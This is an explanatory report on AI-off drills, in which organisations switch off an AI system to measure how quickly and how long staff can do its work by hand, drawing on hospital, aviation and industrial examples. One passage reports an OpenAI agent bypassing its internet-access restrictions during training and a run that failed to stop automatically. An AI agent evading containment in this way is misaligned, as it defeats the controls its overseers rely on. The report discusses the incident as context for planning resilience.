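# AI-off drills: measuring how quickly, how well and how long people can work without AI

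## What an AI-off drill is and what it measures

An AI-off drill is a planned exercise in which an organisation makes an AI system unavailable and its staff do the system's work. That work might be sorting benefit claims, suggesting settings for a chemical process or drafting replies to patients. Observers record how long staff take to produce a first correct result and how much correct work they can keep up afterwards. Organisations run these drills to find out, before a real failure, whether they can function without the AI.

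Few organisations have published results from such drills. Most of the evidence about people taking over from machines comes from hospital computer outages, aviation and nuclear plants, and only some of it applies to AI. When a hospital's computers fail, staff may lose access to patient records and everything else on them. A clerk who loses an AI assistant normally keeps her files, email and telephone, but has to do the reading, judging or writing that the assistant did.

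### The two measures

A hypothetical benefits office receives 60 cases an hour. An AI system reads each application, checks it against the rules and drafts a decision, which a clerk approves or changes. With the AI, the office can complete 100 cases an hour, so it has capacity for 40 more and no queue builds up.

Manual work is work people do without the AI that the organisation has switched off. They can still use other computer systems. During a drill in the benefits office, the clerks still have the case database and the payment system, but they do the reading, rule-checking and drafting themselves.

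Time to manual is the time from the loss of the AI to the first manual result that a check finds correct. Suppose the AI goes down at 9:00, with no cases waiting. By 9:10 a supervisor has shared out the incoming cases and a clerk has opened one. People now have control, so the takeover time is 10 minutes. The clerk issues a decision at 9:25, but a checker finds that she used last year's income limit. The first correct decision comes at 9:40, so the time to manual is 40 minutes. The wrong decision at 9:25 doesn't reduce the backlog (work that has arrived and that nobody has correctly completed). With one case arriving each minute, the backlog at 9:40 is 39.

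Sustainable manual capacity is the rate at which staff can keep producing correct results for a stated period, at a stated quality and with stated staffing. These conditions matter because a team that finishes 70 cases in its first hour, with two managers helping and nobody taking a break, has not shown that it can keep up that rate until Friday. The benefits office needs to finish 60 cases an hour, the rate at which they come in, rather than the 100 it manages with AI. If it works more slowly than that, the backlog grows for as long as the AI stays off. A rate of exactly 60 stops the growth but doesn't clear the cases that piled up in the first 40 minutes.

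An office can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one office, an experienced clerk may settle a simple claim within ten minutes, while most of her colleagues have never decided one alone. Another office may spend two hours looking for its old guidance and then work steadily for days.

### How organisations lose access to AI

An organisation that rents its AI from a developer has little control over when it loses access. The mildest loss is a short outage. OpenAI reported one on its status page that lasted about 30 minutes, when a fault in the automated systems that allocate computing capacity caused some requests to several of its models to slow down or fail. In the benefits office, where the first correct decision took 40 minutes, the AI would have come back before anybody had finished a case by hand. The outage was also partial, and when only some requests fail, staff are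 unsure whether to switch to manual work.

A far longer loss of access began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, told customers that the company had to disable both models abruptly for everyone. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

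The episode shows how quickly a model can become unavailable, but it did little to test dependence on AI. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few organisations could have reorganised their work around it. The order also did not affect Anthropic's other models, so customers could switch to one of those. A customer that switched would have tested its arrangements for changing models, but its staff would not have had to work without AI.

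On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round its restrictions on internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes the company's decision to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference is the running of a trained model, and tool use includes searching the web and executing code. Nothing in the quoted statement shows that a paying customer lost a service. An earlier pause followed a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. OpenAI writes that it paused frontier model inference in its research clusters only for runs with certain abilities, such as executing code.

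The September case therefore supports only the claim that a developer can decide within a week to stop running its best models in a mode that many users value, and that it may be unable to give an end date. OpenAI said that it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Preparing for half an hour without AI does not prepare an organisation for 19 days without it, or for a loss with no known end date.

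### Why a plan to "switch to manual" proves little

Managers asked about such a loss may point to a line in their continuity plan stating that staff will switch to manual work. The line shows that somebody thought of the problem, but not that staff can still do the work, since it could remain in the plan after the last clerk able to work out an entitlement without AI had retired.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the term "paper compliance" for organisations that have governance documents and oversight forms but lack the practical capacity and clear responsibility to act on them. He argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced, and he distinguishes lost ability from leftover procedure. For example, a benefits office could have capable clerks and still get stuck because its case form requires the AI's risk score. To check for lost ability, he suggests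 auditors ask whether staff could do the task competently today without the system. An AI-off drill is about the most direct way to answer that question.

Frimpong's argument is conceptual. One of his two examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and later dropped. He acknowledges that he found no independently verified account of how exposure to the tool affected recruiters' judgement.

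There was reason to expect automation to erode people's skills long before current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described industrial process plants where an automatic controller runs the process and a human operator monitors it. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think operators are unreliable, and leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks include taking over when the controller fails, but automation has removed the daily practice that would have kept operators able to do so.

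Her argument covers three kinds of competence, starting with manual skill. An experienced operator changes the level of a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the controller may perform like an inexperienced operator. When he has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

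Knowledge of how the process behaves also depends on practice. People build it by acting and seeing what happens, and they retrieve from memory what they use often. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. She also worried about supervisors, because telling an operator to call someone senior achieves little if the senior person has not practised either.

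The last kind is a grasp of the current situation. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and acts on very little information. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where managers would dismiss that idea, practice on a simulator.

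Much of this applies to AI in an office, though some of it applies less strongly. A clerk has time to think about a benefit claim because, unlike a chemical process, it doesn't change in the meantime. And the claims that arrive when a supplier's servers fail are ordinary ones, whereas a plant operator usually takes over a process that is already in trouble. The points about knowledge and newcomers transfer better. A clerk who joined after the AI was introduced may have approved thousands of drafts without ever writing a decision. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the problem for anyone whose job is to supervise: an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. Bainbridge's short paper gives reasons to look for a loss of skill but doesn't estimate its size, so how much skill AI users lose, and how quickly, has to be measured.

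### A proposal for 72 hours without AI

One proposal on human fallback, worked out for petrochemical plants, would require an organisation to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, within agreed limits on error. The organisation would set in advance the conditions for taking control away from the AI, such as corrupted sensor data, a process close to its safety limits, or an operator seeing that the AI's advice conflicts with the instrument readings. Console operators could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant technical team, and shift supervisors would decide how long the AI stays off.

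The proposal also sets a time limit of, say, 30 minutes for the unit to be demonstrably stable and inside its prescribed limits without AI. This is closer to time to manual than to takeover time, because taking over the controls is not enough; someone must also verify that the process is where it should be. The 72 hours is how long staff must sustain manual work. Neither number is based on measurements, and a plant would adjust both starting values to its own hazards.

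In an imaginary exercise, an AI optimiser has helped run a high-pressure distillation column for about three years when it begins to recommend more aggressive settings. The column oscillates, alarms contradict each other, and security staff notice suspicious behaviour in the AI's software. The operators switch off the optimiser and the AI that filters their alarms. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer. Newer staff do not know the normal manual settings, and one junior operator realises they have only seen the column run without the optimiser in training slides.

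The story is a fictional script for a tabletop exercise, in which people discuss a scenario without switching anything off. The column does not exist and nobody timed anyone, so "considerably longer" is only what the proposal's author expected to find. The script suggests some sensible things for observers to watch for in a real drill, such as longer alarm lists and slower coordination with neighbouring units, but it is not evidence of how long people need to recover manual control.

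### Shutdown tests, reliance drills and proof drills

Several other tests of AI oversight sound similar to AI-off drills, but an organisation can pass all of them even if its staff can't work without the AI.

In a shutdown test, engineers check whether the machine stops. In OpenAI's September incident, Business Standard reports, a training run did not stop automatically as expected, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. That failure of the off switch is serious, but it doesn't show whether people could do the system's work. Even if the benefits office's switch works perfectly, 60 cases an hour will still arrive at the clerks' desks once the system is off. The two capacities are connected, though, because managers who doubt that their staff can cope without a system have a strong reason to leave it running when it misbehaves.

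A reliance drill leaves the AI on but secretly adds mistakes to its advice, to see whether users reject them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations run these drills. In its example, a doctor alters the diagnoses that a language model gives to medical students, and a student who reports every mistake passes. The investigator can also instruct the model to mislead. When the researchers did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, it attributed a heart sound typical of a hole between the upper chambers of the heart to a narrowed valve. They compare the method to the fake scam emails that companies use to test their employees. The drill is a proposal, and the paper outlines experiments that could show whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

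In a reliance drill, users must notice that the answer in front of them is bad, whereas in an AI-off drill they must produce an answer themselves. A student might well spot an absurd diagnosis and still be unable to reach the right one alone in the time available. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would have solved more effectively alone. An investigator running a reliance drill therefore cannot easily tell over-reliance from sensible deference to a better adviser without knowing how well the user works alone, which an AI-off drill can measure.

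*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, describes a recurring exercise in which a team uses records to reconstruct one recent case that an AI system influenced. The team has to show what went into the system and what came out, which version was running, which inputs shaped the outcome and where they came from, and who was responsible for reviewing it. Bouzoukas shares the premise behind AI-off drills that a written plan is not the same as readiness. He also suggests 72 hours as a possible time limit, but for producing the file, unlike the 72 hours in the proposal for chemical plants. A proof drill doesn't test whether people can work without AI. The benefits office could pass one by retrieving the complete record of a claim it refused in March, yet have nobody on duty who could decide the next claim without the AI.

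## How the AI is switched off: scope, warning and safeguards

The result of an AI-off drill depends on how managers run it. If the benefits office picks its best clerks, gives them a month's notice and switches off the AI on a quiet Monday, its time to manual will probably be much shorter than if it tests whoever is on duty on a busy morning. Neither figure is much use to anyone else unless the office also records what it switched off, for whom, for how long and with how much warning.

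### Which AI to switch off

Managers need a list of every place where AI enters the work. Besides the drafting system, the benefits office may have scanning software that uses AI to read handwriting, an email program that suggests replies, and clerks with chatbots on their own phones. If the office switches off only the drafting system, a clerk can paste an application into one of the other tools, and observers will time how fast staff find a substitute instead of how fast they work without AI. Some AI also acts before a clerk sees anything. If software normally moves urgent claims to the top of the queue, clerks will have to sort the claims themselves when it is off.

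AI features inside other software are the easiest to miss, because suppliers add them to products the organisation already has. Southcoast Health, a non-profit hospital group in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, stores its patient records in Epic, a system whose supplier keeps adding AI features. In an interview, This Week Health's *Leveraging DevOps for an Innovation Startup and Crisis Leadership with Jim Feen* (2026), the group's chief digital and information officer says that a committee of clinicians and administrators reviews every AI model before it goes into use. The committee approved the technical connection to Epic's AI once, but it still reviews each feature that arrives through that connection, such as one that summarises patient charts.

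A register of approvals like this saves a lot of searching, but it lists only the AI that somebody submitted for approval. An observer can look for the rest by sitting with a few clerks, following claims from arrival to payment, and asking where each score, summary and suggested sentence came from.

The organisation chooses which items on the list to disable based on the loss it is preparing for. If that is the failure of a supplier, it disables everything that runs on that supplier's models, including features inside other companies' software. If it is the loss of a single model, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026, the organisation has to disable the backup model as well, or staff will switch to it. The organisation leaves ordinary systems such as the case database on, because otherwise nobody could tell how much of the delay came from losing the AI.

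Technicians can disable the AI by withdrawing the clerks' permission to use it or by blocking the connection to the supplier. Blocking the connection is more like a real outage, because screens freeze and requests time out, but it may also break something that nobody knew depended on it. Permissions are easier to restore than a connection. Drafts and risk scores that the AI produced before the drill may remain in the database, and a clerk who uses them is not working without AI. The office can hide them, or leave them visible, as they would be in a real outage, and count those cases separately. Before the drill starts, somebody should log in as an ordinary clerk and try to use the AI, to confirm that it is off.

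### Who takes part, when and for how long

The people on duty that day should take part, including recent recruits and part-timers. Testing a hand-picked team shows what the office's best people can do, which is useful, but a supplier's servers could fail when those people aren't at work.

The shift chosen for a drill also matters. Hospitals usually plan their computer downtimes for the night, when they have the fewest patients. Night staff therefore get most of the practice, while day staff, who would have far more work to do by hand, get little. A drill at a quiet hour is still a sensible first attempt, but its result is not a reliable forecast for a busy one.

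A drill has to last well beyond the time to manual, or observers will learn almost nothing about sustainable manual capacity. In the benefits office, where the first correct decision took 40 minutes, a drill from 9:00 to 11:00 leaves 80 minutes to measure the rate of manual work. That may be long enough to see whether clerks can get started, but it is too short to show the effects of tiredness, lunch breaks or a change of shift. Digital Health Insights' *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (2026) puts the average hospital downtime after a major computer disruption or cyberattack at more than four weeks. Losing only AI is less disruptive, and no hospital would run a live drill for that long, so any claim about weeks of manual work will rest partly on extrapolation.

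The effects on customers also outlast the drill. Suppose the clerks complete 45 claims an hour after their first correct decision, while 60 an hour arrive. The backlog is 39 at 9:40 and grows by 15 an hour, so it reaches 59 by 11:00. With the AI back on, the office can process 40 more claims an hour than arrive, so it needs about an hour and a half to clear the backlog. The two-hour drill therefore causes delays over a period of about three and a half hours, and managers should plan staffing for that whole period.

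### Starting and stopping the drill

One named person should start the drill, after confirming that the office is adequately staffed, that no other system is failing and that technicians are ready to restore the AI. Many more people should be able to stop it, including those closest to the work. For example, a clerk who sees that a claimant is about to lose her home should be able to have the AI restored without first persuading a director. The proposal for chemical plants included a similar right for console operators to take control from the AI.

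The stop rule sets out the conditions under which the drill ends and the AI comes back on. For the benefits office it might list these:

- a clerk, checker or claimant reports serious harm, or a mistake that nearly caused it
- an urgent claim has waited 45 minutes
- the backlog reaches 90 claims
- the checker finds three wrong refusals
- another system fails, or the office has a real emergency
- the clock reaches 11:00.

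These numbers are illustrations, but an office should be able to explain each number it chooses. This office wants no urgent claim to wait longer than an hour. Technicians need 10 minutes to restore the AI and a clerk then needs 5 minutes to finish the claim, so the drill has to stop once an urgent claim has waited 45 minutes. If it stopped only after an hour, the claim would be finished too late. The backlog limit is 90 claims because the office could clear that many in two and a quarter hours, and so on the same day. If the clerks completed no claims, the backlog would reach 90 at 10:30.

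Managers should fix these numbers in advance because they will be tempted to change them during the drill. They may want to stop early to spare the team embarrassment, or continue for another ten minutes because the team is close to its first correct decision. Technicians should also practise restoring the AI beforehand, since stopping the drill won't help if they can't bring the AI back.

A drill that ends early still gives a result. If the office stops the drill at 9:50 without a correct decision, it should report its time to manual as more than 50 minutes. Leaving out stopped drills will make the office's average look better than its real performance.

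Observers need to sit where the work happens. They record when the AI went off, when a clerk first noticed, when somebody took charge, when the first result went out and when the first correct result went out. A separate checker decides what counts as correct, using the rules rather than the AI's draft, which may be wrong. Observers should stay out of the work, because an experienced observer who answers a clerk's question is helping the team that the drill is meant to test. If observers have to step in, they write down when and why.

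### From tabletop exercises to full live drills

A full live drill takes the AI away from everyone who uses it. Organisations can learn a good deal from exercises that put customers at less risk or no risk, but each leaves something unmeasured.

| Exercise | What happens | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | People discuss a scenario and the AI stays on | Whether people know the plan, who decides and whom they would call | Manual work, and therefore times, rates and errors |
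| Simulator | Staff work on invented cases in a copy of the system without AI | Time to manual and errors, including in cases too dangerous to try live | Real queues, interruptions and customers |
| Parallel manual work | The AI handles real cases while staff do the same ones without seeing its output | Time per case and accuracy, side by side with the AI | The transfer of live work, and the pressure of real consequences |
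| Partial live drill | One team, one site or a share of the cases goes without AI | Time to manual and rate of work on real cases | The strain when everyone needs the same supervisors at once |
| Full live drill | Everyone who uses the AI goes without it | Time to manual, rate of work and backlog for the whole organisation | Anything that happens only after the drill would have ended |

An exercise's name is not a reliable guide to which row it belongs in. Two large American hospital exercises show why it is useful to check what, if anything, was disconnected.

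Operation Vital Signs took place on 21 and 22 July 2026. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026), it was the first national tabletop exercise designed specifically for American healthcare and public health. An average of more than 500 people attended online for a total of eight hours. They worked through a scenario in which outside suppliers and the systems that verify users' identities failed. They discussed how they would keep operating, whom they would ask for help and how they would recover, but did not switch any systems off.

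The scenario resembles how many organisations would lose AI, because their AI usually comes from an outside supplier. The participants exchanged contacts and practical resources, and their early feedback was positive. The organisers had not finished their formal analysis when they wrote the summary, and planned to review a public report in November 2026. That report could not include a time to manual, because the participants spent eight hours in discussion and did no manual work.

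Operation Unplugged, a drill at the Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Baltimore and Washington, seems to have simulated an outage without causing one. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*, an undated article, describes a full-scale drill with 600 active participants, more than 40 command centres, and 30 evaluators and controllers. In the scenario, the computer department notices suspicious activity and cuts all connections to the internet, but nothing in the article shows that anybody disconnected a live system. One hospital's information technology director puts the word "outage" in quotation marks and says that normal operations continued. The head of operations at the group's community practices discusses whether to see patients on a third day without Epic, but that day may have been only part of the scenario.

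Operation Unplugged therefore seems to have been a very large simulation in which command centres made decisions while the hospitals' computers kept running. Its organisers gave more than four months' notice, and staff used the time to print telephone numbers and back up copies of patient records. That preparation was valuable in itself, but it meant the drill could measure only how well command centres coordinate after months of preparation, not how quickly an unprepared ward produces a correct medication order by hand.

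Discussion can still settle questions that are better resolved before a live drill. After a tabletop exercise on a systems outage, staff at UHN, a hospital network in Toronto, concluded that somebody should declare an emergency early when a widespread outage significantly affects patients. An organisation that hasn't agreed who makes that call will spend the first part of a live drill arguing about it. Johns Hopkins had also started with discussion. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *When Technology Fails* (2017) recounts that in January 2017, three months after a real outage of several hours, about 250 people spent most of a day discussing an imaginary power failure at a data centre.

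On-the-spot inspections fall between discussion and a live drill. Yale New Haven Health's *Epic downtime drills ensure units are ready* describes expert teams that visited hospital wards, assessed whether staff were ready for an outage and trained them during the visit. Such visits reveal missing forms and faulty equipment with little effort, but they do not measure how much work a ward can do during an outage.

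Hospitals do something similar to parallel manual work in what Digital Health Insights calls a shadow outage, a simulated attack in which staff switch to paper procedures. The method is easy to set up with AI because software can process a claim twice. The office sends the claimant the AI-assisted decision, while a clerk decides the same claim without AI. If the two decisions differ, a checker finds out which is right. This adds no risk for the claimant as long as the clerk's work doesn't delay other claims. But the clerk knows her decision won't reach the claimant, so she may work faster or less carefully than usual.

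A partial live drill has real consequences but affects fewer people. If the office picks one claim in ten at random and gives it to clerks without AI, it can compare those claims fairly with the rest. The office will probably overestimate what it could do in a full outage, because two clerks working without AI can ask a supervisor whenever they get stuck, while twenty would have to wait their turn.

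### Testing failure on live systems

Software engineers have deliberately caused failures in live services for many years. Google has run company-wide disaster recovery tests, known as DiRT, since 2006. Its engineers break real systems and test whether staff can cope when the people or offices they rely on are unreachable. Netflix later built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond.

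These practices grew into chaos engineering. Engineers predict how a service will behave when part of it fails, cause a small failure and compare the outcome with the prediction. They try a larger failure only if the small one went well. They also try to limit each experiment's "blast radius", the share of users it could affect.

Much of this suits AI-off drills, especially the habit of writing down a prediction. A manager who predicted a time to manual of 15 minutes learns more from a result of 40 minutes than one who predicted nothing. But when Netflix loses a server, others take over within seconds and viewers should notice nothing, whereas a benefits office that loses its AI falls back on a clerk with a rulebook, so claimants may wait longer even if the drill goes perfectly.

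### Southcoast Health's drill at ten in the morning

The Southcoast group ran one of the few live drills that a hospital executive has described in public. It took its patient-record system away from working staff in the middle of a weekday morning, without warning them.

The idea followed a cyberattack on a supplier. Southcoast Health's *Change Healthcare Update* (2024) told patients that the group had learned on 21 February 2024 of an attack on Change Healthcare, a large healthcare services company, and had cut all its connections to the firm. The outage affected hundreds of health systems, pharmacies and vendors across the country, but Southcoast's own systems kept running. Feen recalls that someone on the hospital's medical executive committee later asked why the group held its planned downtimes only on the night shift. Feen agreed that the day and evening shifts should have them too.

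About a year and a half before the February 2026 interview, Southcoast decided to take Epic down without warning the staff who would have to work without it. Feen's team told the governing groups, including those for doctors and nurses, and the chief executive told the board not to worry if it heard that Southcoast was down at 10 o'clock on a Wednesday. Southcoast had announced earlier downtimes, and some practices had responded by not taking patients and using the time for administrative work. Those downtimes had tested very little, because a clinic with no patients can easily work on paper.

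During the exercise, Southcoast activated its full emergency plan, opened a command centre and treated the loss of Epic as a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. Feen says that Epic was offline for two hours, but also that the group moved to its disaster recovery data centre 36 hours later. Digital Health Insights, which calls the group "Suncoast Health", advertised a talk about its "48-hour wargame". These times probably differ because the whole exercise lasted much longer than the loss of Epic, but neither Feen nor Digital Health Insights says so.

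Feen admits that the morning was tough on doctors and staff. Southcoast then asked its leaders whether it should ever repeat the exercise, and all who answered said yes. The group has since renamed its downtimes "business resiliency activities" and plans to hold them on all three shifts.

Everything known about how the drill went comes from Feen, the executive responsible for it, speaking on a friendly podcast. The unanimous vote came from leaders, and he doesn't mention surveying the nurses who had to find paper forms or the patients who had to wait. He also doesn't say how long staff took to complete a first correct order, how many patients they saw or how many errors they made. When the interviewer asked about operations in progress, Feen replied that patient safety was the first objective but didn't explain how the group had protected people in surgery. The drill shows that a hospital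 group can switch off its main computer system during the day and have its leaders want to do it again, but it doesn't show how well the staff coped.

Southcoast's staff also lost far more than AI, since they had no electronic charts or orders. Their two hours without Epic are therefore weak evidence of how doctors would manage if they lost only the AI's summaries of those charts. Southcoast's choices about the time of day, whom to inform and the command centre are much more useful for planning an AI-off drill, as is Feen's advice to other hospitals to write the policies and teach them before trying anything like this.

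### How much difference surprise makes

Southcoast had a practical reason to keep its drills secret, since clinics that were warned emptied their waiting rooms. Secrecy also matters because aviation research suggests that people who respond well to a failure they expect may respond badly when the same failure surprises them.

In a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, researchers tested 18 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, half captains and half first officers. Each pilot flew three flights over about two hours and dealt with seven abnormal events, which included stalls (in which the wing loses lift), sudden wind changes near the ground and engine failures during takeoff. Pilots faced each kind of event in both a form they knew from training and a less expected one. In the familiar wind event, they received a weather warning, a report from an earlier aircraft and an automatic spoken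 alarm. The researchers removed all three from the unexpected version.

The pilots followed the accepted procedure and differed little from one another when the events came as they did in training. When the events were unexpected, they reacted more slowly, often departed from the procedure and varied much more. All of them had passed their regular checks on these events, so the checks had overstated how well prepared they were. Surprise may not explain the whole difference, since a pilot without a wind alarm also has less information.

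Another team tested whether unpredictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them, and practised engine and rudder failures for about 30 minutes. Ten knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated the same runs. The first time the other ten met a failure, they knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers also mixed the order of this group's failures and varied their timing and the wind. This group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

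Both groups then flew a test in which one engine slowly lost power during takeoff and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control of the aircraft. In a separate test with a false airspeed reading, which neither group had practised, the groups did not differ significantly. Varied practice therefore seems to help people apply what they have learned to a new form of the same problem, but not to prepare them for surprises in general. The test came soon after the practice, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

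Surprise is more dangerous for pilots than for clerks. A report for EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that a startled pilot may discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. In laboratory experiments, a sudden loud noise disrupted people's thinking for up to about a minute. Losing a minute can be fatal in an aircraft close to the ground, but a clerk whose AI stops responding can lose one without much harm to anyone.

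The difficulty of recognising an unfamiliar failure transfers better to claims work. A clerk has to work out whether the AI has failed or is merely slow, whether colleagues have the same problem, and when to stop waiting and start deciding claims by hand. In an announced drill, the time to manual includes none of this. The announcement also lets staff find the old guidance and refresh their memory the evening before. This is excellent preparation and a reason to hold announced drills, but it means the drill measures how quickly people switch to manual work when they have just revised.

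The experiment with varied practice also suggests that rehearsals shouldn't always use a clean, complete outage. The office could practise once with the AI entirely off, once with half of the requests failing and once with the AI failing partway through a claim. Nobody has tested whether this helps office staff as it helped the pilots, though it would be easy to try.

### The objection that nobody asked the patients

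An unannounced live drill exposes people to a risk that they did not agree to. A hospital patient would probably object if she knew that the hospital had disabled one of its own systems as a test. She bears the risk, while most of the benefit goes to future patients. Staff have not agreed to the drill either, and some of them will find it very stressful.

A real outage would also happen without anyone's consent, and without observers or a stop rule. Managers may raise this in defence of a drill. It is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify harming a patient in the drill, especially if the hospital could have learned the same thing in a simulator.

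The objection combines two issues. Any live drill puts patients at risk, and surprise adds to that risk by leaving staff no time to prepare. Clinics at Southcoast that stopped taking patients before an announced downtime protected them rather well but ruined the test. An organisation that wants a realistic measurement has to give up some of that protection and make up for it in other ways.

One option is to give staff partial warning. The organisation can announce that a drill will take place one morning in the next two months, so people can read the guidance but can't clear their diaries. Only managers and the people responsible for safety know the date, and they can tell everyone that it is a drill as soon as the AI goes off. This approach keeps most of the surprise and avoids frightening people with a false emergency, but it can't measure how long staff take to notice an outage. The organisation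 can also give customers a general notice that it sometimes practises working without AI and, where possible, a way to opt out, although such a notice does not amount to consent from a patient in an ambulance.

The organisation can also protect certain cases by leaving the AI on for them. In the benefits office these might be claims from people with no money for food, and in a hospital they might be patients in surgery or intensive care. The results then apply only to the work that remained in the drill. If the protected cases are the hardest, as they often will be, the office's results will be better than it would achieve in a real outage, and it should say so when it reports them.

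A further safeguard is to keep the AI running on standby, where the clerks can't see it, while a safety observer compares its drafts with their decisions. A hospital without its record system doesn't have this safeguard. If a clerk is about to refuse a claim that the AI would have approved, the observer can hold the letter until a checker reviews it. Each time the checker finds the clerk wrong, the team records an error, even though the claimant never receives the wrong letter. The comparison would not catch a mistake that the clerk and the AI both make. Keeping the AI running also makes it quicker to restore under the stop rule.

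Staff should rehearse in a simulator or in parallel before any of this, and an organisation that has never done so should not run a surprise drill with real patients. Rehearsal also helps estimate the risk. Suppose that in parallel work clerks get 4 claims in 100 wrong without AI and 2 in 100 with it. In the two-hour drill above they would decide 61 claims by hand, so the office should expect about one extra wrong decision. If it can find and reverse that decision within a day, many people would accept the drill. A hospital that expected one extra wrong dose of a dangerous drug should not run the drill live.

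Some risk remains after these precautions. A patient whose illness nobody has yet recognised as urgent will not be on the list of protected cases. Delays can do harm that nobody connects with the drill, such as when a claimant gives up waiting and never applies again. The AI may fail to restart. The estimate from rehearsal is also probably too low, because rehearsals are calmer than the drill itself. It therefore makes sense to answer as many questions as possible without involving customers, to go live first with a small share of the work, and to reserve unannounced full drills for services that can correct their mistakes.

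## Time to the first correct manual result

Two offices that do equally well in a drill can report times of 27 minutes and 60 minutes if they start and stop the clock at different moments. An organisation that wants to compare its time with another's, or with its own a year later, has to decide before the drill when the clock starts and stops, and record what happens in between.

### When to start and stop the clock

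Suppose the benefits office loses its AI at 9:00 on a morning when nobody expects a drill. Drafts stop arriving without any error message, and the clerks assume the system is slow. After 8 minutes one of them realises it has failed, and the supervisor takes another 7 minutes to confirm this and declare a switch to manual work. The clerks then spend 15 minutes finding the right forms and logins. One of them finishes a first decision 12 minutes later, at 9:42, but it is wrong. Checking and correcting it takes another 18 minutes, so the first correct decision comes at 10:00.

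| The clock starts when | Minutes to the first decision, which is wrong | Minutes to the first correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fails (9:00) | 42 | 60 |
| A clerk notices (9:08) | 34 | 52 |
| The supervisor declares the switch (9:15) | 27 | 45 |

All six figures describe the same morning, but only the 60-minute figure is the time to manual. It is 20 minutes longer than in the earlier example, where a supervisor shared out the cases within 10 minutes of the failure.

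The clock should start when the AI goes off. Starting it at the declaration is convenient, because somebody usually writes that time down, but it leaves out any delay beforehand. If a supervisor took an hour to declare the outage, the office could still record a figure of 45 minutes, even though claimants had been waiting since 9:00. In a drill, the technician who withdraws access knows exactly when the AI went off. In a real outage, the office can take the time from its system logs. If only some requests fail, it can start from the first failed request and report that it did so.

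Timing people from an alert can be misleading. In tests on real cars reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars with driver assistance alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who responded one second after the alert would seem quick, but the car would already have crossed the line.

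The drill also needs a rule for when to stop the clock. If a colleague must approve a decision before it leaves the office, the clock should run until the check is over, because the claimant has to wait for it. If an observer reviews the decisions the next day, the clock should stop when the clerk finishes the first decision that later passes, so that the measured time doesn't include the wait for the review.

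### The stages in between

The total of 60 minutes doesn't tell the office what to fix. For that it needs a time for every step, which for the first claim might look like this:

- 9:00, a technician withdraws access to the AI
- 9:08, a clerk recognises that it has failed
- 9:15, the supervisor declares the switch to manual work
- 9:30, the clerk has the guidance, the form and a working login
- 9:34, she has worked out what the AI had already done with the claim
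- 9:42, she finishes her decision
- 9:48, the checker finds that it is wrong
- 9:57, she finishes a corrected decision
- 10:00, the checker approves it.

Nobody could start on a claim until half the hour had passed. Even a clerk who made no mistakes could not have finished one before 9:42, so an error message and a folder of working logins would help this office more than training clerks to decide claims faster.

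The stages can also have different causes within one person. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving (2025)* separates drivers' immediate reactions, such as looking up and pressing a switch, from the moment they took conscious control. Drivers who were more aware of the situation reacted sooner, but awareness did little to help explain when they took conscious control. Speeding up the first reaction may therefore not speed up the later stages.

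The time people take to notice that the AI is off is the stage most likely to be missing from the record, because in an announced drill they already know. Under American flight-test guidance, test pilots wait before responding to a malfunction because, unlike airline pilots, they know what is about to fail. The guidance assumes that a pilot needs 1 second to detect the fault and 3 seconds to react. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, trace the 3 seconds to a document from 1968, when crews constantly watched their autopilots, and doubt that the figure still holds. An office that announces its drill and then adds two minutes for noticing would also be guessing. It would do better to report the measured time unadjusted and measure noticing separately, for instance by withdrawing the AI from a few clerks without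 warning.

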